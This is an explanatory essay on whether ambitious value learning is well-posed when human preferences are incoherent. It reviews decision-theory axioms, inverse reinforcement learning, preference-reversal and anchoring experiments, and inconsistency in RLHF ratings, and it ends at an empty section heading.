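# Is ambitious value learning well-posed if humans have no coherent utility function?

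## What ambitious value learning asks for, and what would make it a well-posed problem

Ambitious value learning is a proposal from AI safety research in which an AI system would learn everything a person values, as a single utility function, and then act to maximize that function. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the person prefers. If the proposal worked, a machine far more capable than its user could keep serving the user's values in situations the user never foresaw. But people's preferences do not look much like a utility function. They conflict, shift with circumstances, and do not cover most of the outcomes a powerful machine could bring about. Researchers therefore disagree about whether there is anything definite to learn.

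The subject here is one person's preferences. Combining many people's values is a separate problem that would remain even if each person's preferences were coherent.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The usual definition of ambitious value learning comes from *What is ambitious value learning?*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that opens a series of posts called *Value Learning*. Shah starts from the "specification problem" of defining the behaviour one would want from an AI system, as opposed to getting a system to produce it. Writing the definition by hand looks unpromising, because even small errors can lead to bad results. Machine learning, however, is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so the proposal is that the system should infer an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximise it. This is supposed to let the system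 do better than the person by the person's own standards, whereas a system that merely copies the person can at best match them.

For the sake of argument, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data. One could put a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of the life that led there, and watch what the person does. These assumptions remove several practical worries, such as acting on the function before the learning has finished. The remaining question is whether all that behaviour determines, even in principle, a function worth maximising. Shah describes the idea to argue that it is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

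Narrow value learning is learning what a person wants within a limited domain or task. In *What is narrow value learning?* Shah describes it as producing wanted behaviour in some domain without expecting it to generalise to novel circumstances, a definition that includes plain imitation. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, defines it a little differently in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Christiano's narrow learner learns subgoals and instrumental values, such as that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. The ambitious learner knows the user's long-term preferences well enough to keep acting on them if the user died tomorrow. Shah agreed with a reader that the two definitions differ but thought both describe the same thing. Christiano expects the narrow approach to go further than it first appears, but concedes that it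 may not be enough, since people will eventually want machines to make plans that no human would think of. Christiano also doubts that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many of the cases an ambitious learner would have to settle.

### What a utility function requires

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries a utility function can represent. A lottery is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Under their theorem, the preferences must meet four conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how people might violate each one.

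Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or finding them equally good. For example, a person would have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is not obvious that anyone should have an answer.

Transitivity requires that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. A car buyer can violate this by focusing on a different feature in each comparison. The buyer might prefer B to A because B is faster, and C to B because C is safer, but then prefer A to C because A looks better.

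Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In effect, even a very bad outcome can be worth risking if its chance is small enough. Many people say that no chance of death is worth ten dollars, which violates continuity, but they would presumably accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

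Independence requires that whatever two gambles have in common should make no difference to which of them the person prefers. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known violation in the 1950s. It amounts to a raffle with 100 tickets, in which a person makes two separate choices:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
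| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so by independence people should ignore it, and without it the two choices are identical. If *u* is utility, preferring the safe option in the first choice means, once the shared 0.66*u*($2,400) cancels, that 0.34*u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0). Preferring the risky option in the second choice means the reverse, so no assignment of utilities satisfies both.

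Preferences that meet all four conditions are coherent. The theorem guarantees that they can be represented by a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 5 for Cardiff and 4 for Bangkok would represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures with different numbers.

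The theorem only represents preferences that are already coherent. It gives no method for repairing incoherent ones, and it does not show that anyone's preferences meet its conditions. Whether they do depends partly on what "preference" means. Some economists take preferences to be just choices or dispositions to choose, which makes them automatically complete, because a person facing two options has to do something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and people can easily lack such a judgement. A value learner could avoid gaps in preferences by adopting the economists' definition, but it would then count a slip of the hand as a preference, and a system meant to outdo its user needs to distinguish mistakes from preferences.

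### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902, Jacques Hadamard introduced the standard mathematical test for whether a problem is well-posed, originally for equations that describe physical processes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Well-posed problem* gives three conditions: a solution exists for any data, the solution is unique, and a small enough change in the data changes the solution only a little. A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed.

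The third part is needed because data come from measurements, and measurements contain noise. *The well posed student*, a published talk (Bellenot, 2014), illustrates this with the problem of running heat flow backwards. Suppose a rod now has the same temperature along its whole length, except for a ripple of height ε and frequency *n*. One unit of time earlier, the ripple's height was ε multiplied by *e* to the power *n*². If ε is a millionth of a degree and *n* is 5, the earlier height was about 72,000 degrees, so an error too small to measure today makes the earlier temperature unrecoverable.

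Applied to a person's values, the first condition requires that some utility function capture what the person cares about. Shah, replying to readers of the 2018 essay, offered a quick argument that one does. We could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. But ranking all possible action sequences requires complete and transitive preferences over them, and those are the conditions in doubt. One reader also objected that "best" is a normative word that nobody knows how to define precisely. Shah accepted that the word was normative but maintained that in principle there is some best way to make the judgement calls.

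Uniqueness means that the evidence singles out one function, apart from its scale and zero point. Shah's construction fails this condition even if one accepts the ranking, because many functions rank the same sequence highest but rank the rest differently.

The problem is stable if slightly different evidence about the same person would lead to nearly the same function. In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected to the fake memories because giving someone different life experiences produces a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories. Shah also acknowledged that hearing one convincing moral argument and not another could leave someone with different life goals, and that if values depend on experience in this way, the search for a true human utility function is "doomed". The mathematical condition applies only loosely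 here because it needs a measure of distance between bodies of evidence and between answers, and there is no agreed measure for values.

This test comes from mathematics, and writers on value learning seldom state their question in its terms. It suits the question because value learning is an inverse problem: it works back from an observed effect (choices) to a hidden cause (values). Many inverse problems in physics are ill-posed, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems* explains that mathematicians handle these problems by adding information that the data do not contain. Faced with infinitely many solutions, for example, they may take the one closest to a reference point they choose. Value learning differs in one important way, because the rod did have some temperature a moment ago, whether or not anyone can recover it, while part of the dispute here is whether the person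 has a utility function.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the technical field closest to ambitious value learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores states and actions, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the inverse problem as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Most work in the field has a narrow purpose, usually imitation.

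Researchers in this field mostly use "ill-posed" to mean that the solution is not unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything the observer sees. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) both give this example. More data of the same kind does not help, since the ambiguity persists even under perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They also found that, for a class of problems in which the agent's choices include a specific kind of randomness, watching the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. Other researchers instead look for the set of all rewards compatible with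 the behaviour. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) correctly describes this version as well-posed, but a set of rewards is not yet something a machine can maximise.

These results assume a known link between what the agent wants and what it does, and the answer depends heavily on that link. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. An observer who assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero can identify the preferred action in each situation, but generally learns nothing about how the other actions rank. If the observer instead assumes that the learner picks better actions with higher probability according to a fixed formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, the observer can recover the full reward function within a bounded error. But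 the formula requires the learner to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which people do not do. Once the observer has to infer a person's mistakes as well as their values, an impossibility theorem applies.

The survey also notes that two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can still produce considerably different behaviour. Strictly, Hadamard's third condition does not cover this problem, because the condition concerns the step from data to answer and the problem arises afterwards, when the system acts on the answer. But the consequence is as bad for a system that maximises whatever it has learned, because a nearly correct function may not be good enough.

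### Inconsistent, context-dependent and incomplete preferences

Critics of ambitious value learning often say simply that human preferences are incoherent. That covers at least three defects, and they do different damage.

If a person's preferences are inconsistent, there may be no utility function that fits them. Suppose someone prefers job A to job B for the pay, B to C for the shorter commute, and C to A for the colleagues. A utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. (Such a person is also open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money.) When a problem has no exact solution, mathematicians often settle for the candidate that fits the data most closely. Here the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B tie, because each contradicts exactly one of the three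 preferences. Nothing in the preferences shows which one is the mistake, so a closest fit exists but is not unique.

Context-dependence threatens stability. A diner declines dessert when ordering but accepts it when the waiter wheels the trolley past, so a system that asked ten minutes later would have learned something different about the diner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher John Broome's reply to such cases, which is that if the context affects how a person sees an option, it belongs in the description of the option. Dessert with the trolley in view is then a different outcome from dessert on a menu, and the diner is consistent. This reply works in theory, but it multiplies the outcomes and requires the learner to record whichever features of the context matter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*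 (2025) gives an example in which the record is incomplete. How much a user values a machine's action depends on whether the user wants to shut the machine down. If the preference data omit that variable, the machine learns one of the two valuations and misses the other, even when the user is perfectly rational.

If a person's preferences are incomplete, more than one utility function may fit them. Someone torn between life as a nurse and life as a violinist may stay torn after the hospital raises the nursing salary a little. If the person had valued the two careers equally, the raise would have made nursing preferable, so the person must have left them unranked. A utility function cannot leave them unranked, because it must either rank the two careers or tie them. Functions that favour nursing and functions that favour the violin are both consistent with everything the person has said. Most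 decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, do not think such gaps are irrational. They require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other conditions, and there are usually many ways to do so.

How much this matters depends on where the gaps are. A scheduling assistant will rarely encounter one. Christiano lists issues that an ambitious learner would have to settle, including population ethics, which creatures people should care about, and technologies nobody has foreseen. Shah makes the related point that people have not yet developed the criteria by which they would judge novel situations. A machine maximising a complete utility function would act in all these cases based on numbers that the person never supplied.

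## Laboratory choices that reverse when the question changes

One way to find out which of two things a person prefers is to offer both and see which they take. Another is to ask what each is worth to them and compare the prices. If a single utility function determines both answers, the two methods should produce the same ranking. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that they often produce opposite rankings, mostly in the same direction. Psychologists and economists call this effect preference reversal.

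### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, made pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal average payoffs. Each pair had a safe bet, with an excellent chance of a small win, and a long shot, with a poorer chance of a large one. In one pair, the safe bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The long shot was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. They had found in earlier work that choices between gambles depend mostly on the probabilities, while the prices people put on gambles depend mostly on the amounts of money. They therefore expected many people to choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

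In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked one bet from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Nobody played for money. Across six pairs, their answers divided as follows:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
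|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the safe bet, students priced the long shot higher about five times in six. Of the 173 students, 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher. They do not seem to have been indifferent between the bets. Their stated strength of preference averaged about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and was just as high in the pairs where they later reversed.

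Careless answers would produce some mismatches, so Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could produce these. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, the same in both tasks, and misreports that preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let *a* and *b* be the shares in the top row of the table, and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

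*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*).

The left side is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. The students' answers make the right side about 0.29, so no value of *p* fits, whatever the error rates.

Fourteen more students did the experiment individually and for real money. Each made every choice three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Students named a selling price for each bet, and a roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the student played it. Under these rules, the best strategy was to name exactly what the bet was worth to them. Six of the fourteen still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so some of the time.

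In a further experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, students stated the most they would pay for a bet, which produced lower prices for the long shots and fewer reversals. They chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The size of the wins affected prices but had almost no correlation with choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards by too little, whereas choosing between two bets offers no such starting point.

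The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). The reversals survived their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) recount, and real incentives appeared to make them more common, even though imaginary stakes had been an obvious possible cause. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. The patrons reversed their preferences on bets that lose money on average as well as on bets that make money.

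### Prices that follow a random number

Pricing and choosing are different tasks, so pricing might just be a bad way to measure preferences. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec kept the task the same and varied an irrelevant number.

They showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a sum in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. These are the average amounts for four of the products, for the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest:

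| | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

Students with high numbers would pay about three times as much as students with low ones. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that a person's valuations are sensibly ordered but their overall level depends on something irrelevant.

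They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, not an exact figure. A student whose number ends in 25 might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. The range does not settle whether to buy the average wine at $25, but the student has to answer and, for whatever reason, says yes. That answer becomes a precedent that every later price has to fit. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare wine must be worth more.

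A shopper might reasonably treat a suggested price as information about an unfamiliar product. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues next used an unpleasant noise that people could sample for themselves. They played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the payment they would need to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. In another version, the first suggested price a person heard influenced them more than the latest one, as the precedent theory predicts.

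This arbitrariness has limits. In a version with longer noises and social security numbers as the starting point, the number again influenced how much money people demanded. But it had no detectable influence on how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off.

Researchers dispute the size of these effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the experiment with ordinary goods and found "very weak anchoring effects", in a paper that Jason Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. They found none with simple lotteries. Another team reported failing to replicate the work on noises, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the team's results were entirely consistent with the original. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis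 of 53 studies that Maniadis co-wrote, found a moderate effect overall, smaller than the early studies had reported. Irrelevant numbers probably do change valuations, but a threefold difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

Even a moderate effect is a problem for anyone trying to learn a utility function. Each student's prices, taken alone, look as though a utility function produced them, so a learner would find one that fits and have no evidence of a problem. But that solution is unstable, because the same student with a different social security number would have given prices that fit a different function.

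### A hidden ranking or a constructed preference

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes two opposed views of where preferences come from. The economic tradition assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. On this view, noise and bias distort the answers, but a utility function may still lie underneath. The other view is that people construct their preferences as they answer, using whatever the task and context bring to mind. Ariely and colleagues cite Slovic (1995) as part of the research behind this idea. According to Hoeffler and Ariely, most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when they are new to something.

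If the school that posits a hidden ranking is right, a value learner could in principle ask in many different ways, model how each way of asking distorts the answer, and correct for it. If the other school is right and the question creates the preference, there is no preference left to recover after that correction.

Some evidence favours a hidden ranking. Collins and James attribute preference reversals to how the question is asked combined with randomness in people's choices, which is compatible with stable underlying preferences. They also note that James Cox and David Grether made reversals less frequent in 1996. Subjects in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids in response to the market price, which could mean they were learning from it what the bets were worth to them.

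But people can also converge on a value that nobody held beforehand. Ariely and colleagues auctioned the chance to be paid for listening to the noise, in groups of six to eight. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group converged, but on a level that depended on the price the experimenters had first mentioned. Groups that had heard "$1" earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents for groups that had heard "10 cents". An observer who saw only one group could easily conclude, wrongly, that the bidding had revealed a value its members already held.

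Ariely and colleagues go further in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reporting cases in which people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects also described something like constructing a value. One said that the worth of the long shot changed when it stood alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

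Still, these studies can make people look more incoherent than they are. The experimenters gave the long shot and the safe bet nearly the same average payoff, but designed one to offer larger winnings and the other a better chance of winning. Nobody in these studies had trouble preferring a better wine to a worse one or a short noise to a long one. People had trouble when they had to weigh one kind of consideration against another, such as probability against winnings or discomfort against money. Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call the reversals irrational. People use rough methods to save effort, and outside the laboratory those methods may do them little harm. But a machine that maximises a single function needs rates of exchange between these considerations, and must apply them in situations where a rough method may do great harm.

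Transitivity is the subject of a similar dispute. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky induced systematically circular choices. But people whose preferences vary can give circular answers without having a circular preference. Suppose someone ranks three jobs A-B-C on a third of days, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. If an experimenter asks about one pair each day, this person will choose A over B two times in three, and will choose B over C and C over A equally often. The majority answers are circular, although the person's ranking is transitive every day.

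Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so if a person's ranking is transitive at every moment, the three frequencies add up to at most two. Only a total above two shows that the person sometimes has a circular preference, so a single set of circular answers is not enough. Estimating the frequencies takes many repetitions of each question.

A defender of transitivity can therefore explain away much apparent incoherence, but the person in this example has three rankings, and a learner would still have to choose one or decide how to average them. The defence also works less well for preference reversals. The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced it higher in only 12% of the comparisons. If their preferences had merely varied at random, the two figures should have been about the same.

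### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, once found that one of his preferences violated his axioms. He reversed it and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If people generally react as Savage did, their inconsistent choices are mistakes by their own standards, and a value learner could reasonably disregard them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the inconsistency to eleven of the students who had played for real money, and pressed harder where explaining failed. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after learning how the experimenter could turn them into a money pump, and two refused throughout. The bids in a transcript the researchers made available show how the pump works. One student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long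 shot and 400 for the safe bet. The experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy the safe bet back for 400. The student would lose 150 points each time. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

The experimenter openly pushed for change, so these interviews are weak evidence of what the students would have done unprompted. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky used a more balanced method. They gave people choices like Allais's raffle, then showed them arguments for and against the answer they had given. Few people changed their minds, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022).

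In their own experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted to follow before testing whether they followed them. First, 110 participants, mostly students, considered six rules, each a standard axiom shown as a simple diagram. For each one, they could either let the rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. The later choice could determine their pay, so endorsing a rule could affect what they earned. Participants then chose between lotteries selected because people often break the axioms on them. Finally, each participant saw the rules they had endorsed next to the choices that broke them. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

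Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each axiom, to check that they were not just agreeing with whatever they were shown. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. About 85% of participants endorsed each real axiom, and only about 10% endorsed each opposite.

Endorsing an axiom did not make people any more likely to obey it. Among those who endorsed the rule that they should always make the same choice between the same two lotteries, 46% broke it at least once. Altogether there were 468 violations of axioms that the participants had endorsed. In 47% of these cases they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they dropped the axiom. In 37% they left the conflict alone, and the remaining 3% were mixed cases. The proportions varied a good deal between axioms:

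| Axiom | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice whenever the same pair appears | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you did not choose changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Swapping a component that both lotteries share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nothing (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
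| Choose the lottery with the better chance of exceeding any given prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. Tiredness may also explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. Participants left more of them towards the end, although in the main experiment the difference could have been chance. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) found something similar with 596 Cornell students who made hypothetical retirement savings decisions. After seeing where their answers conflicted and reconsidering them, the students were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms tested.

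The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom behind Allais's raffle. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated their experiment online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite just as often. People with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop independence as to obey it. People with lower scores were about twice as likely to obey it as to drop it, which suggests that changing a choice to fit an axiom is not always a sign of careful thought.

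Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time, correcting for large differences in how many violations each participant and axiom supplied. People were reliably more willing to revise their choices for the real axiom than for its opposite only with transitivity and the rule about removing an option. The researchers then tested the option-removal rule in a new experiment with 451 people. Participants who had broken the real rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for those who had broken its opposite. That supports the original finding, but most violations were left uncorrected. About half of the new participants had also endorsed the opposite rule, far more than in the first experiment, which suggests that many were not reading closely.

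Bayle and colleagues also point to two large studies by Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse, from 2024 and 2025, in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's arguments for it. They take this to mean that people reject the axiom, but they also suggest that people may fail to see how the more complicated axioms apply to their choices. If people reject independence, a learner that imposes it overrides their view. Their refusal to revise their choices is little evidence of what they value, however, if they have not understood the axiom. The experiments do not yet distinguish between these explanations.

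There is fairly good evidence that people want their choices to satisfy transitivity and the rule about removing options, but it doesn't show which consistent ranking they had. In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's examples, a participant picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but picks the $6 lottery when the $7 lottery is removed. The participant can repair this by switching to the $6 lottery in the first choice or to the $10 lottery in the second. Nielsen and Rehbeck count either change as a correction, yet the two repairs imply opposite preferences. Their experiment was not designed to find out whether people's revised choices were more or less cautious than the originals.

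Wanting to be consistent can help hide an arbitrary starting point. Ariely and colleagues observe that someone who accepted transitivity and remembered all their past choices would never violate it, even if their first choices had depended on a social security number. A machine that showed people their contradictions and recorded how they resolved them would collect increasingly coherent data, but the ranking it learned could still depend on which question it asked first.

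## Human ratings that shift with wording, time and the AI's influence

Companies that train language models already collect human preferences on a large scale, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people a chatbot's replies, ask them to score a reply or pick the better of two, and train a reward model to predict the answers. They then train the chatbot to give replies with high predicted scores. RLHF has a narrower goal than ambitious value learning, since the scores aren't meant to cover everything a person cares about. But it also assumes that people's answers reveal something stable enough to be worth maximising.

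### Why the fitting always produces an answer

When raters compare pairs of replies, developers usually assume a version of Boltzmann rationality called the Bradley-Terry model. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the scores of two replies, the model gives the chance that a person prefers A as

exp *u*(A) / (exp *u*(A) + exp *u*(B)),

where exp *x* means *e* to the power *x*. A lead of one point means that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. A reply that won every comparison would need an infinite score, so one can add a small penalty for large scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that exactly one set of scores is then best. Small changes in the answers also change those scores only slightly, so the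 fitting meets all three of Hadamard's conditions.

Fitting a reward model to human answers is a well-posed problem whatever the answers are, so it can have a unique solution even if the person had no stable preference to find. If someone always picks reply A over B, B over C and C over A, and the three pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting scores for the three replies are equal. Someone who finds the replies equally good, or who tosses a coin each time, would produce the same scores. When people give numerical ratings, the usual least-squares fit returns the average, however far apart the ratings were.

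### The same rater, the same text, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs of this problem in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. A small language model converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then paired prompts that the same person had rated if their embeddings were similar enough. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the cutoff was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's pairs.

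By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Inconsistency was widespread among raters, with the median rater inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These percentages measure inconsistency imperfectly. In PRISM, nearly all the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different replies. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and reports 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a 15-point gap could reflect careful rating.

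The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave different scores to exactly the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Diagnosis | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (the rater had no real preference) | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
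| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact (the rater misread or misunderstood) | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that a good person cannot lead an insurrection | 63, 85 |

A model fitted to the three scores for the greeting would predict about 53, which describes none of them.

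The diagnoses depend on the researchers' judgement. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a preference that the scores might express, so it is not surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages were classified this way. But a rater's preference might have changed, for instance because they had grown tired of a stock greeting. The researchers acknowledge that an unstable preference and a missing one can produce the same scores. They examined only repeats with inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases do not show how often people contradict themselves.

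PluriHarms is better suited to measuring the effect of wording. In three of its seven pairs, the two prompts made the same request in different words. Scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In one pair, both prompts asked how to manipulate a nuclear reactor dangerously. One person rated them 100 and 0, and the average ratings were 80 and 65. Random errors would largely cancel out over the 91 people who rated both prompts, so the gap between the averages suggests that the wording shifted ratings in one direction, an effect that adding more raters would not remove.

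### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

An obvious remedy is to drop the raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently, by grouping the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. This measure is doubtful because a theme can include both mild and serious requests, which a careful rater would score differently.

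An appendix describes simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Some close verdicts would probably change with any change of raters, so not all of these reversals are evidence that inconsistency had corrupted the labels.

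The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. A developer who keeps only consistent raters therefore adopts a stricter standard of harm, even if unintentionally. That standard is not necessarily the right one, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering for consistency produces better reward models.

They also respond to the objection that better statistical models could handle the noise, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each rater. They reply that someone with no opinion needs different treatment from someone whose opinion depends on the wording, and that ordinary noise models do not account for errors that lean towards leniency. But they accept that variation can carry information. Someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and it can make sense to train on that preference.

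The researchers argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied systematically with wording and content. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences between raters, so screening by these traits would not help. Developers could instead repeat 5–8% of the items to identify the least reliable raters at a modest cost.

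### Telling a change of mind from noise

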